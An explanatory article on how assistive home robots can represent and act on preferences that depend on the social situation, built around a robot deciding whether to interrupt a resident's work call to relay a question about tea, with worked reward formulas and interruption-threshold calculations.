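# Context-dependent preferences in assistive robots: when an instruction is right or wrong depending on the social situation

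## Why the same instruction can be right or wrong

An assistive robot helps a person with daily tasks at home or in care, through physical action, speech or both. People instruct these robots in ordinary words, and many of their instructions are right in one social situation and wrong in another. Researchers studying context-dependent preferences try to describe this difference precisely enough for a robot to learn it and a person to check it.

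Changing one fact about a situation can change the right response to an instruction. The following errand, with names added, comes from *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated household weeks by Kim, Lee and colleagues. Ana and Ben share a house with a robot that can move around, talk and carry things. Ana is in the kitchen and tells the robot to ask Ben about a cup of tea. Ben is in the study on a work call, and the house has a rule against speaking to anyone on a work call.

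| What the robot finds at the study | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Ben is on a work call | Wait at the door and ask when the call ends |
| The call has just ended | Ask now |
| The house is on fire | Interrupt the call at once to warn Ben |
| Ben is on a call but has said that interruptions are welcome | Probably ask now |

Ana's words are the same in every row. The fire is unusual because it overrides both Ana's errand, since nobody wants the robot to start by mentioning tea, and the rule that protected Ben's call. The last row includes "probably" because the answer depends on the purpose of the house rule, which its wording doesn't specify.

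### What assistive robots do today

In *Helping People Through Space and Time*, Newman, Aronson and colleagues define assistance by who controls the actions and who controls the goal. A white cane controls neither, a conventional robot controls both, and an assistive robot chooses its own actions to serve the user's goal. Ana wants to know about the tea, for example, but the robot decides whether to knock, wait or come back later. Most of what can go wrong socially comes from this choice of actions.

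Definitions of "assistive robot" vary. In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) use the term only for machines that help physically with tasks such as eating, washing and moving about, and use "socially-assistive robot" for those that help mainly by talking. They add that such categories often overlap in practice. The tea errand requires a robot to move around and speak, so the wider sense, which covers both kinds, is more useful.

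In Durham, New Hampshire, for example, a wheeled robot rolls into Brenda and Brian Marquis's living room several times a day. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury. The robot asks whether he wants to exercise, waits for a yes or no, and then plays a workout video on the screen that serves as its face. It also reminds him to eat lunch, drink water and take medication, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). The robot is a Stretch 4, made by Hello Robot, and a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the pilot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study with people who have severe paralysis, an older Stretch fetched objects for a mock meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. It drove and communicated on its own, but a person controlled the arm remotely.

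Robots like these are still rare in real homes. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), in which people with quadriplegia steered a robot at home through muscle signals, found relatively few other systems in repeated home use. Humanoids were further off. ABC News reported in May 2026 that they were far from useful in most homes, and that one could fall and hurt a person with limited mobility. But even a robot that can only roll up and speak can choose a bad moment. Brian's exercise prompt would be as unwelcome in the middle of a phone call as Ana's question about tea.

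### Instructions, contexts, preferences and norms

An instruction to a robot normally gives a goal but leaves out the conditions under which the speaker would still want it carried out. Ana does not add "unless Ben is busy" because a human housemate would not need to be told.

Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025), in *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 58 robotics papers that made real use of the phrase "social context" and found that only four defined it. Their own definition builds on one by the computer scientist Anind Dey, who defined context as any information that characterises the situation of a relevant person, place or object. Relevance depends on the task. For an indoor tour-guide app, the other people on the tour are context because they could affect which sites the user visits, but the weather is not, because it changes nothing. Thompson and colleagues apply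 this idea to robots by counting a fact about the people, the place or the relations between them as part of the social context if it influences the interaction.

Bystanders are part of the context. In one of their examples, a robot guides a visitor to an office where other people are working. Those people take no part in the exchange, but their attention may lead both robot and visitor to speak more quietly. By the same reasoning, Ben's colleague on the other end of the line is part of the context for the tea errand. Context can also change while the robot is moving. For example, the call can end while the robot is still in the hallway. For judging instructions, though, the test needs a small shift, from facts that do influence what happens to facts that can change whether an action is right. If a robot barges in on Ben during his call, the call has not influenced the robot's behaviour,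 but it is still the reason the robot was wrong to barge in.

A preference is a person's ranking of the actions a robot could take. Some preferences come close to plain settings. Participants in the paralysis study were asked about three of these: how fast the robot moves, how often it sends notifications and how far away it stands. A preference is context-dependent if the ranking changes with the situation. While Ben is on the call, waiting is better than asking, but the order reverses when the call ends. Even the settings may be context-dependent, since a notification rate that suits a quiet morning can be wrong during a nap.

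A norm is a rule of conduct that a household, group or society shares. If Ben hates interruptions, that is a preference, whereas the house rule about work calls is a norm that would protect Ana or a visiting cousin just as well.

Engineers have two main ways of building these preferences into a robot. A reward function gives higher scores to behaviour that people prefer, and the robot is designed to seek high scores. For the tea errand, the function has to account for the situation as well as the action, or it will give asking during the call the same score as asking after it. A safety specification is an explicit, checkable statement of what the system must and must not do. Scores trade off against each other, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a small rudeness, whereas a specification is either met or violated. Thompson and colleagues draw a related distinction, treating safety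 constraints as hard limits on a robot and the social norms of a place as soft ones. The rule about work calls is soft in that sense, since a fire overrides it.

### Whose wishes the situation brings in

When a fact about the situation changes the right response, it does so because of the person who gave the order, other people nearby, or the household and culture as a whole.

In the simplest case, the right response depends on who gives the instruction. If Ana says "the usual, please", she wants unsweetened black coffee, but if Ben says it, he wants a latte with syrup. Ana's choice affects nobody else, and she can change it at any time by saying so. The robot needs to remember each person's routines without inferring them too quickly. Kim and colleagues accept something as a routine only after at least two observations, so a robot that treats a single late glass of wine as a habit fails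 their test.

Whether an instruction is right can also depend on the claims of other people present. Ana is hot and asks for the air conditioning in the living room, but Ben is in there with a cold and has already asked for it to stay off. Kim and colleagues look for a response that points out the conflict and offers to cool Ana's own room instead. Newman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people a robot should consider besides the user. A "target of assistance" is someone whose goals count as much as the user's. An "interactant" is anyone else the robot's actions may affect, who is owed normal consideration but has no say over the goal. When a person with a spinal cord injury eats at a restaurant with a robotic arm, the friends at the table are interactants. Ben is a target because he lives in the house and the robot serves him too. A plumber working in the same living room would be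 an interactant, whom the robot should treat with courtesy but who would have no say over the temperature.

In a care home, more people have a stake in what the robot does, and their preferences can conflict. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that clinicians may want detailed monitoring data from the robot while residents want strict limits on what it records, and that staff may like automation that saves them time while families would rather have a human visit. It isn't obvious that any one group's preferences should automatically take priority.

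House and cultural rules apply whether or not anyone complains at the time. Suppose a house doesn't allow speakers to be used between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., but allows the television on mute. If Ana asks for the news at 11:10 p.m. to see the weather, the robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. An example of a cultural rule is serving elders before children at Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, which a robot cannot infer from looking around the room.

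These sources should be kept apart because different people can set them aside. Ana can revise her own order, but she cannot agree to cold air on Ben's behalf, and neither of them alone can repeal a rule that the household made together. The tea table includes a "probably" because the rule about work calls may serve one purpose or two, and somebody has to tell the robot which. If the rule exists only for the comfort of whoever is on the phone, Ben's welcome lifts it. If it also exists to keep stray voices out of confidential meetings, Ben's colleagues have a claim too, and his welcome may not be enough.

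### Why finishing the task is not enough

Researchers mostly judge household robots by task completion, as Han, Kim and Jo note in *RobotValues* (2026). A robot that maximised only task completion would interrupt Ben's call. Ana's task is complete once Ben has heard the question and the answer has come back, and the quickest way to do that is to go through the study door in the middle of the call. Waiting would take longer and earn the robot nothing. The robot would be working correctly but pursuing the wrong objective.

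Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, measured how large this gap can be. They built 550 simulated first-person scenes in which a planner can reach an everyday goal by either respecting or breaking a social norm. The instruction never mentions the norm, but the scene contains visible evidence of it, such as a crosswalk, a queue or someone's belongings. Avoiding an interruption is one of the eleven task types. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) planned every scene at three levels of guidance about the norm, for 1,650 trials per level. With no hint about norms, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. Even if every trial that kept the norm also reached the goal, the models reached the goal while breaking the norm in at least 42.7% of trials, all of which a completion score would count as successes.

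The models could often comply better than they did unprompted. A broad reminder such as "traffic rules" raised compliance, and stating the specific rule raised it further. These scenes are short and synthetic, and newer models may well do better without reminders. Completion would still be a poor target, because the crosswalk and the shortcut both end at the destination and a score based only on arrival cannot distinguish them.

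Sometimes a robot has to choose between tasks. Han and colleagues describe a hallway with water on the floor and a woman crying against the wall. The robot could mop up before someone slips or try to comfort her. The researchers regard neither choice as simply correct, and counting finished tasks gives no reason to prefer one.

### Why a fixed list of commands and prohibitions fails too

The natural fix is to give the robot a list of commands it always obeys and things it never does. People can read the list and predict what the robot will do, which matters for users with cognitive decline and for care staff, who may switch off a system that adds to their workload. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend simple, repeatable cues over complex dialogue for much the same reason. Where a robot does adapt to its user, they want people to be able to review and undo the changes.

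But two sensible entries, "always deliver a message when asked" and "never speak to someone on a call", conflict on Ana's errand. A robot that always follows the first interrupts Ben's call, while one that always follows the second stands silent at the study door even if the house is on fire. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a robot fails if it breaks the house rule, and it also fails if it refuses or does nothing, because Ben still needs to hear the question. It passes if it waits and then asks, which neither entry tells it to do.

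In another case from the same benchmark, a resident on a call is standing in a doorway that the robot needs to pass through on an errand. Here the robot should apologise for interrupting and ask to squeeze past. The rule "never speak to a person on a call" therefore fits the study door case but not this one. A designer can add exceptions to the list for doorways and fires, but homes differ a great deal in layout, routine and who is around to help, so other homes will need different exceptions.

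A longer list of rules also doesn't help much if the robot can't tell which one applies. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms for each scene, retrieved from a bank of 150,000. This improved compliance less than a plain description of the relevant people and objects without any norms. The difficulty seems to lie more in noticing which facts matter than in knowing the rules. Stating a priority outright doesn't guarantee the right action either. Han and colleagues told ten vision-language models (models trained on images and text that can describe a scene and plan actions in it) which value to put first. When that value went against a model's default preference, the models picked the wrong action 80% of the time on average.

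People can check the list, and that is the feature worth keeping. They can also check rules with exceptions, of the form "when X then Y unless Z", provided the robot can find out whether X and Z are true.

Designers first represent the preference so that it can vary with the situation, and decide how the robot should act on it, including when to interrupt and when not to obey. Next, they learn what people want, both from the general public and from the household the robot serves. Finally, they write these preferences as rules, check the rules before anyone relies on them, enforce them while the robot runs, and test the robot in simulated homes.

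## How to represent a preference that depends on the situation

The main difficulty with Ana's tea errand is that the better option depends on whether Ben is on a call. Suppose speaking to him is worth +2 if he is free and −4 if he is on a call, and waiting is worth 0 either way. These numbers are invented, but they rank the two options correctly in both situations.

Designers often build a reward function by adding up terms, one for each feature, meaning a measurable property of the situation or the action. Let *speak* be 1 if the robot speaks and 0 if it waits, and let *call* be 1 if Ben is on a call and 0 if he is free. The additive version is

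R = a × speak + b × call

Speaking to Ben while he is free has to score 2, so a = 2. Waiting during a call has to score 0, so b = 0. Speaking during a call then also scores 2, when it should score −4. No other choice of a and b fixes this. Whether or not a call is under way when the robot reaches the study, b adds the same amount to the scores for speaking and waiting, so the difference between them is always a. A large negative b would only penalize the call itself, which the robot can't affect.

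Multiplying the two features solves the problem:

R = 2 × speak − 6 × speak × call

The product equals 1 only if the robot speaks during a call, and that case now scores 2 − 6 = −4. The other three cases keep their values. Statisticians call a product like this an interaction term.

The additive version assumes what *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) calls preferential independence, which means that a person ranks the values of one set of variables the same way whatever values the rest take. Ben's ranking of speaking and waiting flips when he is on a call, so it fails this test. Adding up terms requires a stronger condition, which *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) states in terms of lotteries. The person must be indifferent between any two gambles that give each attribute, taken separately, the same odds. A coin toss between "speak during a call" and "wait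 while Ben is free" gives a 50% chance of speaking and a 50% chance of a call. So does a coin toss between "speak while Ben is free" and "wait during a call", but one toss is worth −2 on average and the other +1.

Designers still like additive rewards because they can ask people about each term separately. Scoring every outcome individually soon becomes impractical, since twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million combinations.

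### Four ways to bring the context in

| Representation | The tea errand | Data needed | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function per context | "Free": speaking +2. "On a call": speaking −4 | A fresh set for every context | Easy for a few contexts, hopeless for thousands |
| One function with context as an input, R(state, action, context) | A learned function that returns +2 or −4 | Often a lot, covering many combinations | Poor if it is a neural network, though people can try cases on it |
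| Fixed features with weights that shift | The weight on speaking moves from +2 to −4 | Moderate | Fair, if people understand the features |
| Rules with conditions | "When Ben is on a call, wait, unless there is a fire" | Little or none if people write the rules | Good, if the wording is plain |

Using a separate reward function for each context is the simplest approach to understand, though it wastes the most learning. Ten yes-or-no facts about the household give 1,024 contexts, and nothing the robot learns when Ben is on the telephone carries over to when he is on a video call. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) object to this approach in *Context Matters*, using the example of a robot arm working near a stove. When the stove heats up, the robot has to learn a new reward from scratch, even though the person's wish for safety hasn't changed.

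A single function that takes the context as an input can use what it learns in one context in others. If it is a neural network, it can learn the product of *speak* and *call* by itself, along with more complicated patterns that nobody thought of. But it needs examples in which those facts vary, and Ben can't interpret its weights, so he can check it only by trying cases and looking at the scores.

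One compromise is to let the weights on the features shift with the context. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) studies how to recover a reward function from an expert's behaviour, with doctors' treatment of sepsis as the main application. In the simplest version, the reward is cᵀWφ, where φ is a list of k feature values, c is a list of d numbers describing the context, and W is a d-by-k table of weights. For the tea errand, φ contains only *speak*, and W has two entries, 2 and −4. The context c is (1, 0) when Ben is free, which gives *speak* a weight of 2, and (0, 1) when he is on a call, which gives it a weight of −4.

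This representation needs far fewer weights when there are many contexts. Ten context numbers and twenty features require 200 weights, whereas a separate list of twenty weights for each of 1,024 contexts requires 20,480. One demonstration per context was enough for the method. Its running time did not grow with the number of contexts, while that of standard algorithms that treat the context as part of the state did.

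But weights that shift in proportion to each fact can't capture every preference. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a person choosing evening dress wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match in colour and a white shirt if they differ. Neither the jacket nor the trousers alone favours either shirt. If each garment separately adds to or subtracts from the weight on red, the total for the two matching outfits must equal the total for the two mismatched ones, so red can't win in both matching cases and lose in both mismatched ones. The designer has to give each combination its own entry, which makes the table of weights grow again.

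Interactions also make individual weights harder to interpret. In the tea formula, speaking during a call has a value of −4, although the interaction's weight is −6. The same reward can be written without the −6, as 2 × speak × free − 4 × speak × call, where *free* is 1 − *call*. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains that when a model's terms share attributes, value can "flow" from one term to another, so a single term no longer represents a preference that a person would recognise. Anyone reviewing such a robot should therefore look at the total scores for whole situations and ignore the individual weights.

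Rules are the easiest to read. In a CP-net, which Boutilier and colleagues propose, a person names the facts that affect a choice and ranks the options for each combination of those facts. Ben's table has two rows if only the call matters, and eight if a fire and his own welcome matter too. He can fill it in without training data, but he has to know which facts to name. Because the table only ranks options, it doesn't settle whether the robot should speak when it is 70% sure that Ben is free. Numerical values do settle this. If speaking is worth +2 when he is free and −4 when he isn't, the robot should speak when the chance that he is free is above two thirds.

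A rule gives Ben little more control than a neural network if its wording is too hard for him to understand. Engineers often write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. In tests with people, *STL* (2023) found that such specifications are not inherently easy for humans to interpret, and that experts in formal methods were overconfident about how well they understood them.

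Designers can combine these approaches. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) say that people find numerical weights hard to set or understand, so their system stores a person's wishes as sentences with conditions attached, such as the type of room or whether anyone is present. A language model turns the sentences that apply into four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, speed, distance from objects and distance from people, and a separate controller uses these weights to steer the robot. When instructed to keep well away from people, a Toyota robot in a home kitchen stayed an average of 2.01 metres from them, up from 1.42 metres.

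In a study, 24 participants rated the rules from the better of two language models 6.35 out of 7 for interpretability. They judged only the text and never saw the robot act on it, so their ratings don't show whether they would approve of its movements. Translating the rules into weights can also introduce errors. Across 27 scenes, the best model's weights differed from hand-chosen targets by 0.10 on average.

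### Does the preference change, or only the facts?

The formula with the −6 can be read in two ways. The first is that Ben's attitude to being spoken to changes from +2 to −4 when his phone rings. The second is that his attitudes stay the same. He values getting messages at +2 and having a call interrupted at −6, and a robot that speaks during a call both delivers a message and interrupts the call. Both readings give the same values, so no amount of data from these two situations can show which is correct.

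Dietrich and List (2016) give the economists' version of this distinction in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. They suppose that people choose by considering some properties of their options and ignoring others. Context can then affect a choice by changing which properties a person considers, or because some of the properties themselves involve the context, such as whether an option conforms to a local norm. "Breaks into a call" is a property of the second kind. Speaking has this property at two o'clock but not at three, though Ben dislikes the property at both times.

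Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also argue that the underlying preference is stable, but in their account the context changes how much each feature matters. A person who prefers safety to speed prefers it whether the stove is hot or cold, and the heat determines how much the robot's distance from the stove matters for safety. Their method learns these effects one feature at a time, and it needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. This is strong evidence that the method is efficient. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had built them with stable preferences over features that the context adjusts, so the comparison is weak evidence about how often real people's preferences work that way.

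The choice between the readings matters when the robot meets a new situation. Suppose it has seen Ben only free or on calls, and it now finds him in the study with a client who has come in person. A robot that stores "on a call: −4" has no reason to wait, because there is no call. One that stores "breaks into a conversation at work: −6" waits without needing a new example. Now suppose that Ben is on a call but has been listening to hold music for ten minutes. The label "on a call" still gives −4, but there is no conversation to break into, so the stable concern gives +2. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* points out that properties can be combined in new ways, so this kind of explanation can help predict choices in contexts that nobody has observed.

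This kind of transfer depends on identifying the right concern. Ben may object to calls being interrupted because of the noise, because he loses his train of thought, or because the meeting is confidential. All three reasons fit the data from ordinary calls. If the robot silently shows its question about tea on its screen, noise is no longer an issue, but he may still lose his train of thought. If the designer guesses the wrong reason, the robot will confidently draw wrong conclusions about new situations, which may be worse than treating each one as new and asking.

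Some evidence suggests that people's norms are closely tied to particular places. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle describe an experiment in which 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a boardroom, and listed what one is supposed or allowed to do there. Among the seven most common "supposed to" answers for each of eight scenes, 95% came up in only one scene, and for permitted actions the figure was 84%. This probably overstates the difference, because people list what is distinctive about a place and leave out what is allowed almost everywhere. Still, a robot that applied its library rules in a boardroom would miss most of the norms people think are worth mentioning for boardrooms.

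Preferences sometimes change outright. After a year of missed messages, Ben might decide that he would rather hear them during calls. A modeller can always explain such a change by adding a fact to the context and calling the preference stable, but this helps a robot only if it can observe that fact. If Ben wants interruptions only while Ana is ill, the illness belongs in the context. If he has simply changed his mind, the robot should replace the old number.

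A stable concern is the better starting point if the designer can name it and the household agrees with the description. It needs less data, it extends to new cases, and Ben can dispute it. Separate entries are safer when nobody can explain why the answers differ.

### When the designer leaves the context out

Suppose that the designer never included calls in the model. The robot collects ratings of its past attempts to speak to Ben, and 80% of them come from moments when he was free. Its estimate of the value of speaking is the average:

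0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−4) = +0.8

Waiting is worth 0 and the robot estimates that speaking is worth 0.8, so it always speaks, even during calls. More data of the same kind only makes the robot more certain of that estimate. The average also depends on when the ratings were collected. If they come from a quiet month and Ben now spends 60% of his day on calls, always speaking yields an average of −1.6 per attempt, while the robot's estimate is still +0.8.

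*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this problem hidden context, meaning information that affects people's feedback but never reaches the model that learns from it. The paper is about chatbots that learn from human ratings. In one example, which has the same proportions as Ben's calls, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from students, perhaps 80% of whom have high-income families. Most of the students don't want to read about grants for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave the grants out, which badly harms the few who need them.

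The form of the feedback also affects what a system learns. From numerical ratings, it learns each option's average value, as in the calculation above. Many systems instead ask people only which of two options they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard way of learning from these answers ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option, regardless of how strong the preference is.

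Suppose that interrupting a call were rated −40 instead of −4, because Ben might lose a client. The average rating for speaking would fall to −6.4, and a robot that learned from ratings would stay quiet. Speaking would still win 80% of comparisons, so a robot that learned from comparisons would keep speaking. When some of the context is hidden, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the average value. If a robot's rare mistakes do much more harm than its common successes do good, that is a good reason to ask people how bad an action was, as well as which action was better.

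Designers can at least look for signs that the recorded features leave something out. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score for each option with a range of possible scores and calculate how much of the variation the recorded features explain. For the tea errand with calls left out, the figure is about 5% when calculated from the true values, so almost everything that determines whether speaking is good lies outside the model. On real chatbot data, one version of the method explained 89% of the variation when raters had judged only helpfulness and 77% when they had judged only harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two sets without labels, the figure fell to 53%.

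A low figure is a reason to look for a missing fact, but it doesn't show which fact is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a more cautious policy, ranking chatbot answers by a pessimistic estimate from the bottom of each range. On a set of manipulative prompts, the model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time with standard training and 13% with the pessimistic estimate. But caution doesn't make up for the missing fact. At the study door, the same policy would compare −4 with 0 and always wait, so Ben would never hear about the tea.

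Designers leave out context partly because their field defines it narrowly. Of the four explicit definitions of social context that Thompson and colleagues found, one covers only the positions and speeds of the people and robots nearby, and another covers only the angle between two of them as they approach each other. These definitions may be enough for a robot to get down a corridor without a collision, but when Ben sits still at his desk, his position and speed are the same whether or not he is on a call.

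### Holding a norm as an interval

A robot may also be unsure what the household's norm is. Sarathy and colleagues use Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, to give each norm an interval [α, β]. The lower number, α, is the weight of evidence for the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. If 0.6 of the robot's evidence supports a ban on interrupting calls, 0.1 counts against it and 0.3 is inconclusive, the interval is [0.6, 0.9]. With no evidence, the interval is [0, 1].

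A single probability doesn't show how much evidence a robot has. A robot that has just arrived in the house and one that has heard equally strong evidence for and against a ban might both put the chance of a ban at 50%. The new robot's interval is [0, 1], and it should ask someone. The other robot's interval is close to [0.5, 0.5], and asking the same question again probably won't help. It needs to find out what distinguishes the occasions when people said yes from those when they said no, which may well be a missing piece of context.

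In practice, an interval's width can mix the two problems. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, report that a robot heard "no" about talking quietly in one library and "yes" in another, and ended up with the interval [0, 0.5], which doesn't show how the libraries differed.

An interval can show that a robot has little evidence, but it can still be wrong if the robot assigns evidence to the wrong context. Sarathy and colleagues tested this with two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom, learning from people's judgments about what each place permits. In the data, 42% of people said that talking was permitted in the library. An agent that always knew which room it was in learned the interval [0.27, 0.64], which contains 0.42. An agent that was unsure near the doorway learned [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but excludes 0.42. It had counted observations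 from the doorway towards both rooms, so judgments that talking was permitted in the boardroom raised its estimate for the library, and the extra observations narrowed the interval.

### Facts the robot cannot see

Adding calls to the model helps only if the robot can tell when Ben is on one. In the system that Sethuraman and colleagues built, the description of a scene has entries for objects, distances, lighting, the type of room and whether people are present, plus a summary of a sentence or two, so a call could appear only in the summary. The vision-language model they chose named the type of room correctly in 98.6% of 70 test photographs but found only 53.6% of the objects. Newer models will probably do better. The researchers warn that the system may fail if the vision-language model reports people who aren't there or misses people who are.

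Delay is another problem. Their robot took almost ten seconds on average to describe a scene and more than three to turn the rules into weights. Until the new weights are ready, the controller keeps steering with the ones from the earlier scene, so if Ben answers the phone, the robot can go on acting as if he hadn't.

The representation needs a way to record that a fact is unknown, because even a robot with better vision can't see through a closed study door. The entry for people in the system by Sethuraman and colleagues allows only yes or no. If the robot at Ben's door records "no call" when it can't tell, it scores speaking at +2 and speaks. If it records "unknown" and Ben is free 80% of the time, speaking scores +0.8, which still beats waiting. If it always knew whether Ben was on a call, it could speak when he was free and wait otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Checking his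 calendar or listening at the door is therefore worth up to 0.8 points per errand, provided Ben doesn't mind the robot listening.

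## Deciding whether to interrupt someone

Ben's study door is closed, so the robot can't tell whether he is on a call, but it still has to speak or wait. The usual rule weighs what the household gains if the robot speaks now against what Ben loses if he turns out to be busy:

1. Estimate p, the probability that the person is busy.
2. Estimate c, the cost of interrupting the person if they are busy.
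3. Estimate b, the benefit of speaking now instead of later.
4. Speak if b is greater than p × c. Otherwise wait, and estimate again when something changes.

Speaking brings benefit b whether or not the person is busy, but does harm c only if they are. Its average value is therefore b − pc, where p is the probability that the person is busy. Waiting has a value of 0, because b is the benefit of speaking now rather than later. Suppose b is 1 and c is 5 for Ana's question about tea. If there is a 10% chance that Ben is busy, the value of speaking is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the chance is 40%, the value is 1 − 2 = −1. At 20%, speaking and waiting are equally good.

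| What the robot has to say | b | c | When to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Ben like tea? | 1 | 5 | If the chance that he is busy is below 20% |
| A courier needs his signature and is about to leave | 3 | 5 | If the chance is below 60% |
| The smoke alarm is sounding | 1,000 | 5 | Always |

These numbers are invented, and only the ratio of b to c affects the threshold. With the smoke alarm, speaking is worth 995 even if Ben is certainly busy, so the robot shouldn't take time to estimate p. The earlier values for speaking to Ben follow the same rule, with b = 2 and c = 6.

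The rule is correct only if a busy person still takes in the message. If Ben is busy and waves the robot away, the question disturbs him without any benefit, and the threshold for asking about tea drops from 20% to 1/6, or about 17%. This hardly changes the decision about tea, but a smoke alarm warning that Ben doesn't hear is useless, so the robot should repeat it until he responds.

### Where the rule comes from

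*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start an action.) If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it was in between, LookOut asked the user first.

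Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, since the program could act or not and the user could want help or not. Acting and not acting have the same expected value at one particular probability, p*, and the program should act above it. Solving for p* gives

p* = L / (L + G)

where G is what the user gains from help they want and L is what they lose from help they don't want. For the tea errand, Ben being free takes the place of the user wanting help. Speaking gains 1 if he is free and loses 4 if he is busy, since the interruption costs 5 but the message still gets through. So p* is 4/5, and the robot should speak if it is more than 80% sure that Ben is free.

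The threshold depends on the situation. Unwanted help does more harm to someone deep in another task, so the program should require a higher probability that help is wanted before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when wanted help doesn't come, so the threshold should be lower. LookOut let its users set the four values or skip them and set the thresholds directly. A household may well find it easier to set the thresholds, since few people could say in numbers how much Ben's concentration is worth.

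*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) shows one way to estimate b and c. It lists states of attention such as focused writing, a meeting, casual conversation and private time, rather than just busy and free. Each state has its own cost of interruption, and the system averages these costs, weighted by how likely each state is. The benefit is the estimated rate at which a message loses value, multiplied by the delay an alert would save. People check their email now and then anyway, so an alert saves only the time until their next check.

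Suppose Ana's question loses 0.05 points of value for each minute it waits. Telling Ben now is worth 1 point, as above, if his call has 20 minutes left, but only 0.2 points if it has 4 minutes left. In the second case, the threshold falls from 20% to 4%. So the robot needs to estimate when Ben will next be free as well as whether he is free now. For the first estimate, his calendar may be more useful than the robot's camera.

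Horvitz and colleagues also consider saving up messages. Three messages for Ben worth 1 point each are worth 3 together, and the robot has to interrupt him only once. If the longer interruption carries a penalty of 6 points instead of 5, the threshold is 50%. They warn that adding up the values can exaggerate the benefit, since several messages in a row may be about the same thing.

Designers still use this trade-off. *PASK* (2026), on AI assistants that offer help unprompted, scores an assistant on how useful its help is and how disruptive its interruptions are. A weight, λ, sets how much the disruption counts. Someone has to choose λ, and the chosen value will suit some people better than others.

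### Waiting, signalling silently or asking someone else

A robot at the study door can do more than speak or wait. *See, Foresee, Act*, a 2026 system for shop assistants, treats silence as one of five possible interventions, called "Hold", and forecasts what will happen under each one. The robot on the tea errand can compare its options in the same way.

| Option | 10% chance that Ben is busy | 30% chance | 60% chance |
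|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the tea aloud | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Ask aloud, "Is this a good time?" | +0.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Show the tea question silently on a screen | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table keeps b at 1 and c at 5. It assumes that Ben has a 50% chance of noticing the screen, which takes away 1 point if he is busy. Asking whether it is a good time takes away 4 points if he is busy and reduces the benefit by 0.1 points if he is free. With these numbers, the robot should speak when the chance that Ben is busy is 10%, use the screen when it is 30% and wait when it is 60%.

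A robot that delays an interruption does best to wait for a break in what the person is doing. Research on notifications has found natural breakpoints at which interruptions are least disruptive, according to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), and unrequested help is generally more disruptive the busier the person is. Breaks can be short. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, point out that a cook may accept an interruption while washing their hands but reject one while cutting ingredients.

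Wearable sensors can detect some of these breaks. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for augmented-reality glasses that guides people through tasks with many steps, such as making tea. The wearer's head moves a lot while they look for the water bottle and stays still while they pour, so head movement helps to show when their attention is shifting between steps. The assistant's timing was up to 2.29 times as accurate as that of the comparison systems, and 90% of 20 participants found it useful. A robot across the room can't measure these movements nearly as well as glasses can.

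Silent signals have a long history too. LookOut could leave a red check mark on a small icon, and the user could point at the icon to see what the program was offering. A silent signal suits a question about tea, because it doesn't matter much if Ben misses it, but it is a poor way to report a fire.

The robot can avoid interrupting Ben if someone else can help. Anyone in the house can tell it where the teabags are. Only Ben knows whether he wants tea, but the robot can go back to Ana and tell her that his door is shut, and she may decide to make him a cup anyway.

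### Why "Is this a good time?" is already an interruption

In the table, asking whether it is a good time is never the best option. If Ben is on a call, answering the question makes him lose track of the conversation, and he still doesn't know about the tea. If he is free, the question only adds an exchange.

Asking looked better in LookOut because a user could ignore an on-screen question, and it would disappear with an apology. Horvitz expected a needless question to do less harm than a needless action, so LookOut asked when the probability that the user wanted help was middling. If a busy Ben could dismiss the robot's question with a loss of 1 point instead of 4, asking would beat both speaking and waiting whenever the chance that he was busy was between about 3% and 47%. A robot that lifts a hand in the doorway and waits for a nod may come close to that 1-point loss.

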